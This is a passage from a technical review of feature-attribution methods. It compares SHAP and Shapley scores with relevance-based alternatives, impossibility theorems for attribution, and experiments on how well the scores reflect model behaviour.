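More recently, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) took almost the opposite approach in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. They suggest a single minimal axiom: a feature's importance is zero if and only if it gives no further information about the outcome once all the other features are known. They object that Shapley scores give weight to features that are merely correlated with a useful one. In their simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depended on only one of them, but the other also received a clearly non-zero global Shapley score.

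Reyero Lobo and colleagues also discuss a stricter set of axioms by Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman, under which correlations between features must not affect importance at all. They doubt that this suits every purpose. When predicting house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area give overlapping information, and someone interested in what each adds to the other would want lower scores for both.

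The proposals disagree about the examples in this section:

| Feature | Related to the outcome by itself | Adds information to all the others | Catav and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two identical copies | yes | no | 1 bit |
| Age in the disease model | no | yes | 1/2 bit |
| One entry in the disagreement rule | no | yes | 1 bit |

Age must score zero under Haufe and colleagues' property, but the minimal axiom requires a non-zero score. The minimal axiom would also give zero to both copies of a duplicated feature, even though the outcome can't be predicted without at least one of them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, so an analyst has to remove duplicates first.

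Giving age a positive score can mislead a scientist who reads the score causally. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) illustrates this with a dataset that records gum chewing and earaches but not smoking. Smokers chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. A gum chewer without an earache is therefore more likely to smoke, and so more likely to get cancer. Earaches help predict cancer once gum chewing is known, even though earaches and cancer are unrelated.

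### Scores that cannot agree across settings

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* also proves that some combinations of requirements are impossible. If the global worth of each set of features is the average of its worth in individual cases, one would expect a feature's global importance to be the average of its importance in those cases. Catav and colleagues' score cannot meet this requirement because it uses a maximum. Suppose that in one case a feature adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it follows another feature, and in a second case the reverse. Its score is 1 in both cases. Averaged over the cases, the feature adds 1/2 in either position, so its global score is only 1/2. Shapley scores meet the requirement because they use averages throughout.

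Shapley scores have trouble meeting a different requirement, that if a model predicts the outcome perfectly, its scores should match those for the data. The proof relies on duplicate features, such as height in centimetres and in inches. In the copy example, let the outcome equal the original. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ are both perfect. By the dummy axiom, the copy scores 0 in one model and the original scores 0 in the other. Both must therefore score 0 for the data, which is absurd, since either feature predicts the outcome with certainty. Conditional scores avoid the contradiction by giving 1/4 to each feature in both models, including the feature that the model doesn't use.

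## Shapley scores that give weight to irrelevant features

SHAP can give irrelevant features nonzero scores even when features are independent. For the loan applicant who has only savings, the savings and the missing guarantor are irrelevant to the denial because neither belongs to a sufficient set. They still score 2/24 and −1/24, compared with −10/24 for income, because the averages behind these scores include people who have income, for whom savings and guarantors matter.

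The same happens to every applicant in the loan table except P and Q, who have no irrelevant features. But the ranking is still right in all six cases, because each relevant feature has a larger absolute score than each irrelevant one.

The ranking is wrong for other models too. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's rankings with those from exact Shapley values, using classifiers for which an efficient exact algorithm exists. The two rankings almost never matched. They also found that the exact values themselves sometimes placed irrelevant features above relevant ones or gave relevant features a score of zero.

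### A model whose only relevant feature scores zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example with two independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1=1\\ 3/2 & \text{if } x_1=0,\ x_2=1\\ -1/2 & \text{if } x_1=0,\ x_2=0\end{cases}$$

The instance is (1, 1), with an output of 1. The output stays at 1 as long as x₁ does, whatever happens to x₂, and it changes as soon as x₁ changes. The only sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, and x₂ is irrelevant. The SHAP scores depend on four averages:

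| Features known | Possible outputs | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac54\right)=\tfrac18-\tfrac18=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\,(1-1)=\tfrac14$$

If x₁ is learned first, the expected output rises by 1/4. If x₂ is learned first, this rules out the output of −1/2 and raises the expected output above 1, so learning x₁ then lowers it by 1/4. These two effects cancel, so x₁ gets a score of 0. The score of x₂ comes entirely from its effect on inputs with x₁ = 0, even though x₁ is not 0 in the instance.

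These scores satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. They sum to 1/4, the output minus its average, and x₂ is not a dummy, because it changes the output whenever x₁ is 0. The example is one of a family in which the two outputs for x₁ = 0 are 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α. In this family x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores α, so the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large.

Comparing the instance with a single baseline instead of an average does not avoid the problem. Létoffé and his co-authors show this with a model that outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. With instance (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 if it changes first and lowers it from 2 to 1 if it changes second. These effects average to 0, so x₁ gets a baseline Shapley score of 0, and x₂ gets the full difference of 1 between the outputs for the instance and the baseline.

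### Classifiers with numbered classes and with two classes

In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues revisited a classifier with three features and classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. Features 1 and 2 are binary, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. The class is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. The paper's expected values imply that, of the six inputs where feature 1 is 0, four are in class 0, one is in class 4 and one is in class 7. For the instance (1, 1, 2), feature 1 is again the only relevant feature, but its SHAP score is 0, while the irrelevant features 2 and 3 score 0.083 and −0.5.

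One objection to this example is that class numbers are often just names. If we renumber classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3 and change nothing else about the classifier, feature 1 scores 0.28, feature 2 scores 0.03 and feature 3 scores −0.22, so the relevant feature now comes first. Scores based on averaged class numbers therefore depend on the numbering. The obvious remedy is to score membership of one class instead, coded as 1 or 0.

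That remedy is not enough. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) proved in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that for any number of binary features from four up, there is a yes/no classifier and an instance for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

A feature that decides every case can also score zero. Suppose a program has an on/off switch and checks three yes/no entries on a form. It accepts forms whose entries all agree when the switch is on, and all other forms when it is off, so flipping the switch always reverses the decision. Suppose also that all 16 combinations of entries and switch settings are equally common, and consider a form with three "yes" entries and the switch on, which the program accepts.

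| Entries already known | Acceptance chance before learning the switch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |

The switch is equally likely to be in any of the four positions in the order, so its score is the average change, which is 0. Each of the three entries scores 1/6. The exclusive-or rule also gave zeros, but only relative to one particular baseline, while the comparison here is with the average form.

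### Continuous models

The jumps in these models are not essential either. A function is Lipschitz-continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, a property that researchers value because it limits what small alterations of an input can do. In the same 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues constructed a Lipschitz-continuous version of the two-feature model, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 2. For α = 1/4, the output simplifies to 1 + c(x₁ − 1), where the slope c depends on both features:

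| | x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 1 | 7x₂ − 6 |
| x₁ ≥ 1 | 2 | 3 − x₂ |

At x₁ = 1, the output is 1 for every x₂. The slope in x₁ is never below 1, so raising x₁ always raises the output. For the instance (1, 1), the four expected values are the same as in the binary model, and so are the scores, 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. The paper also sketches how to smooth the boundaries between the four regions with polynomials, so that the result holds for infinitely differentiable functions.

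### A value function based on guarantees

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* places the fault in the value function and keeps Shapley's formula. Its main proposal gives a set of features a worth of 1 if it guarantees the outcome, and 0 if it does not:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(y)=f(x) \text{ for all inputs } y \text{ with } y_S=x_S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For numerical outputs, "equal" becomes "within a chosen threshold". For P, this gives the glove market, so income scores 2/3, and savings and the guarantor score 1/6 each. For the applicant who has only savings, the missing income now scores 1 and everything else scores 0. In the two-feature model, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the switch example, all four features score 1/4 because only the full set guarantees acceptance.

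Létoffé and colleagues require the scores to comply with relevance, meaning that a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The new scores comply. Fixing another feature never breaks a guarantee, so a feature never has negative effects to cancel its positive ones. If a feature belongs to a sufficient set, it adds 1 when the rest of that set is already fixed. Conversely, if a feature adds 1 to some set, the enlarged set contains a sufficient set, which must include the feature because otherwise the guarantee would have held without it.

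The scores must also stay the same when the classes are renumbered, as long as the instance's class keeps a number of its own. The new scores meet this requirement because they depend only on whether an output matches the instance's class. For the same reason, they work for classes such as "cat" and "dog", which can't be averaged.

Q's scores are also 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The paper proves that the Shapley values are always the same if a set instead has a worth of 1 when changing its features can overturn the outcome. P and Q illustrate this theorem because each one's sufficient sets are the other's contrastive sets.

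The paper also considers a milder change, in which a set's value is the probability that the output stays the same when the features outside it vary. On six small decision trees from earlier counterexamples, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible instances. A version with this value function did so for none of them. But for an accepted form in the switch example, this probability is the chance of acceptance, so the switch still scores 0.

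The guarantee-based scores are harder to compute. Even for a class of logical circuits whose exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, the new scores are NP-hard to compute, because computing them would also determine which features are relevant, which is an NP-complete problem for these circuits.

### Aggregating sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Other researchers build scores directly from the list of sufficient sets. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024) observe that one sufficient set gives a customer very little information. In their example, a bank approves anyone over 20 who borrows for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than $50,000 in the bank. A customer who meets all three conditions has three sufficient sets. If the bank reports only age and purpose, the customer cannot tell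 whether the credit score mattered, although it would have been enough alone.

They propose three ways to combine the sets, each of which gives irrelevant features a score of zero:

- The Holler-Packel index counts the sufficient sets that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but a set of k features contributes only 1/k.
- The Responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the feature.

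Both counting indices satisfy symmetry and an axiom called minimal monotonicity, under which a feature's score cannot fall if it gains sufficient sets without losing any, and cannot change if its sufficient sets stay the same. They differ in the total their scores must add up to, which is the combined size of all the sufficient sets for Holler-Packel and the number of sets for Deegan-Packel. The Responsibility index follows from different axioms. One makes a feature's score depend on its smallest sufficient set. Under another, a feature formed by merging relevant features cannot score higher than the sum of their separate scores.

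Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score can combine minimal monotonicity, symmetry and zeros for irrelevant features with a fixed total of 1. For example, if a bank looks only at income, an approved applicant's income must score 1. If the bank starts to accept savings as an alternative, an applicant with both has the sufficient sets {income} and {savings}. Income still has the same sufficient set, so it must still score 1. By the same argument, savings must score 1 too, which brings the total to 2. The guarantee-based Shapley scores always sum to 1, but they violate minimal monotonicity because income's score falls from 1 to 1/2 when savings become an alternative.

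Huang and colleagues object that a value function of 0 or 1 treats all sets that fail to guarantee the outcome as equally useless, even if some come closer than others. Their 2025 scores count the adversarial examples that a set rules out. For each contrastive set C, let w(C) be the number of altered inputs that change exactly the features in C and get a different output. Fixing any feature in C rules all of these out. With n contrastive sets, the Shapley version of the score is

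$$\phi_j=\frac1n\sum_{C\ni j}\frac{w(C)}{|C|}$$

and the Banzhaf version replaces |C| with 2 to the power |C| − 1. The two agree if no contrastive set has more than two members. In their three-feature example, where the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} account for one, four and two of the seven altered inputs, the features score 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Both versions give zero only to irrelevant features and do not depend on how the classes are numbered.

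| Score (income, savings, guarantor) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley value of guarantees | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Adversarial examples ruled out | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

All five scores comply with relevance, but they differ in whether they rank P's income above P's savings, and by how much. Compliance determines which features score zero, but not what the other features score.

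Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on a classifier that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from race alone, but switched to two unrelated features on unrealistic inputs to hide its use of race. On the version designed to fool SHAP, the SHAP software ranked race first for 41.6 percent of defendants. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices both ranked it first for 86.7 percent, and the Responsibility index for 94.6 percent. But the indices allow ties, and the Responsibility index also ranked each of the unrelated features first for about 61 percent of defendants. Sufficient sets also cover unrealistic inputs, where the classifier does use the unrelated features.

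Huang and colleagues reported running times of 0.006 seconds per instance for a decision tree trained on census data and more than eight minutes for an ensemble of boosted trees that classified vehicles. SHAP took a thousandth of a second for the same ensemble.

### Comparing the rankings on real data

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) built a tool called nuSHAP to see how much the choice of value function matters in practice. It estimates the guarantee-based Shapley scores from random orders of the features. Proving guarantees over all inputs would take too long for large models, so nuSHAP checks them only on a sample of inputs. For each explanation, the researchers gave nuSHAP the same inputs that the SHAP software had used. They explained 50 predictions for each of ten tabular datasets and 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

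They compared the rankings by rank-biased overlap, which looks at the top one, top two and so on up to the top five features of both lists:

$$\text{overlap}=\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{1}{2^d}\cdot\frac{\text{features shared by the two top-}d\text{ lists}}{d}$$

The first place carries half the weight. Two lists that agree on the top feature and on none of the next four score 0.69. Identical lists score 0.97, or 0.94 if the dataset has only four features. The researchers ranked the SHAP scores both with their signs and by absolute size, and the table gives the two averages as a range. The last column gives the average overlap of two random rankings.

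| Model | Dataset (number of features) | Average overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adult (14) | 0.31–0.37 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | corral (6) | 0.50–0.53 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree | iris (4) | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Decision tree | mux6 (6) | 0.69–0.70 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | connect-4 (42) | 0.19–0.21 | 0.04 |
| Nearest neighbours | spambase (57) | 0.41–0.42 | 0.03 |
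| Nearest neighbours | spectf (44) | 0.19–0.20 | 0.04 |
| Boosted trees | clean1 (166) | 0.12–0.17 | 0.01 |
| Boosted trees | coil2000 (85) | 0.05–0.08 | 0.02 |
| Boosted trees | dna (180) | 0.17–0.43 | 0.01 |
| Neural network | MNIST (784) | 0.0 | 0.002 |

Both the 2025 paper and the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores. That fits MNIST, where the highest overlap for any image was 0.06, but not the other datasets in the table. On iris the rankings are nearly identical, and on every tabular dataset the average overlap is well above that of random rankings. It would be fairer to say that the two methods often give different top features, and more so when there are many features.

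The disagreement does not show which ranking is better, and some of it may come from how nuSHAP works. Features that are irrelevant within the sample all tie at zero, so their order is arbitrary, which can lower the overlap even if both methods agree on the features that matter. Guarantees over a sample can also be accidental. A single pixel counts as guaranteeing the digit if no sampled image with a different label has the same brightness there. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model.

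The scores can disagree much less in individual cases. For one person in a dataset on reoffending, Huang and colleagues found that SHAP, their own Banzhaf score and a weighted count of sufficient sets all ranked the same four features highest, though not in the same order: age, prison violations, prior offences and whether the crime was against property.

### Is relevance the right standard?

Critics and defenders of SHAP could agree about what the scores measure. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain that measures of voting power record how often a voter is critical to a winning coalition, whereas SHAP scores measure contributions relative to the model's expected output. The critics think this difference causes the misleading scores. A defender can reply that SHAP scores have a different purpose, which is to divide the difference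 between the model's output for a given input and its average output among the features.

On this view, a score of zero for the only relevant feature is often unremarkable. Consider a model that outputs x₁, where x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. At x₁ = 1, the SHAP score of x₁ is 0 even though the model uses no other feature, because the output equals the average and there is no difference to explain. The zero in the continuous counterexample arises partly for the same reason, since x₁ = 1 is again the average value. The score of 1/4 for x₂ is harder to defend this way. Some feature has to account for the gap between 1 and 3/4, but a reader who takes this score to mean that x₂ affected the output at (1, 1) will be wrong.

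Relevance has weaknesses as a standard, particularly for numerical outputs. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* treats outputs in the two-feature model as similar if they differ by at most 0.5. Under that threshold, 3/2 is similar to 1, so fixing x₂ = 1 is enough to keep the output similar, which makes x₂ relevant. The paper's argument therefore requires a smaller threshold. In the continuous version, x₂ is irrelevant at exactly x₁ = 1. At x₁ = 1.2, the output varies between 1.2 and 1.4 as x₂ changes, so x₂ is relevant under a threshold of 0.1. The SHAP score of x₂ changes only gradually between these two points.

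In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), the critics answer two other objections. The first is that they only require sufficient sets to have no superfluous members, and that a stricter definition might give different results. The paper points out that the smallest sufficient sets are among these sets, so a feature that appears in none of them would still be irrelevant under a stricter definition. The second objection is that the example classifiers are artificial, and the paper replies that the number of counterexamples is vast. This shows that the problem extends beyond a few unusual cases, but it doesn't show how often the problem affects models that people use. Infinitely many counterexamples could still be a small share of all classifiers, and Huang and Marques-Silva list the distribution of such cases as a topic for further research.

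A more practical defence is that SHAP has proved useful. Létoffé and colleagues quote Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge its limitations but point to its part in discoveries in science, engineering and business. The critics reply that being popular doesn't make SHAP rigorous, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that depend on the software. A scientist can use new data to test a hypothesis based on SHAP scores, so a misleading score may only waste time, but a customer who receives a single explanation for a refused loan usually has no such check.

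## What a score reveals about how the model would respond

A customer may see a positive score for income and conclude that earning more would help, or see a score of zero for savings and conclude that saving more would not. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether scores support such conclusions. They cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorems cover every score that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP.

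### Deciding from the scores alone

Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to a distance δ and the others stay fixed. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output stays flat or that it rises. They know the instance, the baseline and the scores, but cannot run the model. Let h be the user's decision rule, which turns the scores A(f) into a probability of answering "rises". Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its worst case:

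$$\text{specificity}=\min_{f\ \text{flat}}\,[1-h(A(f))],\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\min_{f\ \text{rising}}\,h(A(f))$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all flat models, and sensitivity is the lowest across all rising models. Sensitivity here has its statistical meaning, which is unrelated to the axiom of the same name. That axiom requires a nonzero score for a feature that alone accounts for a difference in output.

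A user who always answers "rises" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and one who tosses a coin has 1/2 for both. For any rule that ignores the scores, the two numbers add up to 1. The theorem is that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on complete and linear scores can do better:

$$\text{specificity}\leq 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

### Why one score fits rising, flat and falling models

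If a model has only one feature, completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. That average covers the feature's whole range, but the user is asking about a small part of that range.

For example, suppose a bank sets the size of a loan from income alone. Incomes are spread evenly from −1 to 1 on some scale, and the applicant's income is 0. Let f be the loan in thousands of dollars, above or below what this applicant gets now. It changes with slope a for incomes up to 0.2 and with slope b for higher ones:

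$$f(t)=\begin{cases}a\,t & t\leq 0.2\\ 0.2a+b\,(t-0.2) & t>0.2\end{cases}$$

The average of f is 0.16(b − a) and f(0) is 0, so the score for the applicant's income is 0.16(a − b). The applicant needs to know a to work out what a change of up to 0.2 would do, but the score gives only the difference between the two slopes.

| Loan near the applicant's income | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises with income | 1 | −5.25 | 1 |
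| flat | 0 | −6.25 | 1 |
| falls with income | −1 | −7.25 | 1 |
| flat | 0 | 6.25 | −1 |

Models that respond in opposite ways can have the same score, and scores can also differ between models that respond identically. The theorem follows because a flat model and a rising model can have the same scores. The rule then outputs "rises" with the same probability q for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − q and its sensitivity at most q, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

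Linearity extends the argument to several features. Bilodeau and colleagues take it to mean that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score its own function would get alone. One can therefore build the example for a single feature and let the others contribute nothing. Conditional SHAP scores can violate this condition when features are correlated. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for these scores but say it would need a different proof.

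The theorem limits what a user can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, but later papers sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Caraker and colleagues' own result is about retraining. If two features are correlated and equally useful, one trained model may rely more on the first and another on the second. A ranking then cannot reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and also put every pair of features in order. Averaging scores over many retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves such features tied.

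### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the stretch that the user asks about, because the proof adjusts the model there. If the baseline is the training data, a single record outside the stretch is enough. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to include functions that follow either hypothesis near the instance and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Limiting how steep the models can be does not avoid the problem, since less steep models can also share a score.

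The proof is for continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that it would also work for discrete features with more than a few values. It does not apply to the loan classifier with three yes/no features, because savings have only one other value, the one the user is asking about, and so there is no other part of the range to adjust.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline average. A user who knows that difference can work out the weight, unless the difference is 0, in which case the score is 0 whatever the weight.

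Gradients can also avoid it, because they do not depend on how the model behaves far from the instance. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a rule based on the gradient can have perfect specificity and sensitivity for small enough changes. But they choose the distance after fixing the model, so their proof does not provide one distance that works for every model in a rich class. For any distance fixed in advance, some model is flat at the instance and rises sharply just within that distance. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes another local score, based on variance, because SHAP depends on the model's behaviour far from the instance.

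### Whether trained models behave this badly

The theorem shows that misleading pairs of models exist, but not how often training produces them. A bank's training procedure may rarely produce a model whose output rises gently near an applicant and then falls sharply. In that case a user could learn something from the scores, but only by assuming that such models are rare, which the scores do not confirm.

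Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. The first is a calculation for the simple functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that, at x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs with probability between 1/4 and 1/2 if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1.

The proof also assumes, without stating it, that the baseline has a mean of 0. For the same family of models, the choice of baseline can make the sign of a score fairly reliable or quite unreliable. Let n = 2 and let the baseline consist of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal parts. The slope is positive if a exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only if a exceeds 2.78, so their signs disagree about 31 percent of the time. If the baseline is instead the single point 0.8, the average of X² is the same, but the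 score is positive once a exceeds 0.56, and the signs disagree only about 2 percent of the time.

The other evidence comes from experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, about wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone. The other three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. They found the true response by moving one feature to 20 values within 10 percent of its range in either direction. They then tested two tasks:

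- **Recourse:** does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? The rule answered yes if the score was above a threshold.
- **Spurious features:** does the output vary more than it does in 80 percent of comparison cases? The rule answered yes if the absolute score was above a threshold.

Across 40 thresholds, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the instance. On the images, every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for the tabular data were simpler, which would make the gradient a better guide to the effect of moderate changes.

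The recourse results may have another explanation. In a linear model with a positive weight, a person with a below-average value gets a negative score, although raising the value would raise the output. A rule that uses only the score would therefore often fail even for a linear model, although the weight can be calculated from the score and the person's value together. The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation, since they were generally worse with a baseline of average values than with a baseline of minimum values, which no instance falls below. The experiment is good evidence against reading a positive score as advice to raise the feature, which Bilodeau and colleagues say is how published applications use such scores. It is weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about how the model would respond.

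A more recent test found that scores give some information about how the model would respond. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 sentences to compare SHAP scores for a trained model's internal features with the effects of switching those features off. Scores computed for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effect better than scores averaged over many sentences. They also seemed better at showing which features mattered most, but this advantage came from distinguishing active features from inactive ones, and it disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence.

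### Querying the model directly

Someone who can run the model can test its response directly instead of inferring it from scores. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure for deciding whether the output stays at 0 or reaches at least ε somewhere within the distance δ. One picks n values at random within that distance, runs the model on each, and concludes that the feature matters if any output is above 0.

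This is the single-change test with many values. Because an effect might lie between the values tried, the procedure needs a known limit L on how fast the output can change. If the output reaches ε at some point, it must then be above 0 everywhere within ε/L of that point. These values make up a share 2ε/(Lδ) of the range, so

$$\text{specificity}=1,\qquad \text{sensitivity}=1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

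For L = 1, a change in output of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, the share is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92 percent. Testing p features jointly, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, reduces the share to its pth power. For ten features, the share is about 1 in 9,500, so a sensitivity of 90 percent takes about 22,000 runs, which the paper rounds to 20,000.

However, the formula is too optimistic because it assumes that the output peaks well inside the range. If the peak is at the edge, only half of the surrounding interval lies within the range. With ten features and a peak in a corner, the share falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, and the procedure needs about 22 million runs. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature solves this. Every value in a feature's range is then within 0.0084 of a tested value, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs are certain to find the effect.

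Twenty features would need about 3.5 billion runs on the same grid. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless one knows more about the model than its maximum steepness. Testing the ten features one at a time would take only 30 runs but would miss joint effects, such as the effect of removing both P's savings and P's guarantor.

They also call for methods that optimise the user's task directly. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as an example. The method learns an order for a language model's internal components so that, for every k, keeping the first k preserves the model's behaviour as well as possible. The user chooses the measure of how well behaviour is preserved. The impossibility theorem does not apply to the method because it produces an order rather than amounts that must add up.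 Being outside the theorem would not by itself make the method reliable, but the method also led a public benchmark for this task, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

### How far the axioms determine the scores

Taimeskhanov and Garreau examine completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which they call "Sensitivity". For a function of one feature, these axioms leave no choice: that feature gets the whole difference from the baseline. A smooth model of several features is a linear function, which is a sum of such functions, plus a remainder R due to curvature. Any score that satisfies the axioms therefore has the form

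$$A(x,f)=\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x')+A(x,R)$$

The first term multiplies each feature's gradient at a chosen point x₀ by the feature's distance from the baseline x′. The second term has a length of at most K·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's maximum curvature, and K limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. For a linear model, M is 0, so only the first term remains.

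Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms make every method resemble gradient times input, so other methods may share its faults, such as highlighting edges in images. But the bound is weak when the curvature is large. For the function $x_1^2x_2$ at (1,1), with baseline (0,0), gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 1, whereas baseline Shapley gives 1/2 each.

The bound also does not cover integrated gradients, because that method has no finite K. For example, adding 0.01·sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01, but it raises one integrated-gradients score by 100 and lowers the other by 100 along the line from (0,0) to (1,1).

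Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness contradicts a rule that would make scores more local, which is that any feature with no effect near the instance must score zero. Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns more than $50,000, the applicant earns $80,000 and the baseline is $20,000. Small changes in income have no effect, so the local rule requires a score of 0. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference in outcome between the applicant and the baseline, which is 1 because only the applicant gets the loan.

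Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. It starts with the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One decides what score each feature should get for such a model, then approximates the real model by a weighted sum of many small boxes and adds up the scores. If small changes in the model's outputs cause only small changes in the scores, the result is always an integral:

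$$A_j(x,f)=\int f(y)\,d\mu_{j,x}(y)$$

Here μ assigns a weight to each region of the input space, and choosing a method means choosing these weights. With one choice, feature j's score is the average output when j keeps its current value and the other features vary. For Q, income then scores 0, and savings and guarantor score 1/4 each. Favourite colour gets the highest score, the overall average of 3/8, even though the bank ignores it. Subtracting the overall average from every score would give colour a score of 0.

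The weights can also be negative. A weight of 1 on the altered input and −1 on the original gives f(x[i := b]) − f(x), the comparison made in the single-change test. The construction therefore includes scores that show how the model responds to a particular change, but it does not require a designer to choose one of them.

### What users need to know about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user can learn from an explanation, given what the user already knows about the model. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs, where the prediction being explained does not rule out that pattern by itself. This is a weak requirement, since learning something about a tiny region around the instance is enough.

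| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited steepness | a function whose steepness is limited and cannot change too quickly |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree with a known maximum depth |

The result for SHAP holds because an instance's scores depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one value with the instance. With continuous features, randomly chosen inputs almost never share a value with it. A deep enough tree can put each of these inputs in its own tiny region and give it any output without changing the scores. The same argument works for any finite number of explanations. It even works when the model is a sum of separate trees, one per feature. SHAP then reports each feature's exact contribution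 at its current value, but the contribution may be quite different at a value right next to it.

Günther and colleagues consider such explanations reasonable aids for exploring data or debugging code, but not for high-risk decisions, where people expect reliable conclusions. Their theorems concern what a user can rule out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could show that some models are improbable, which would often be enough in practice.

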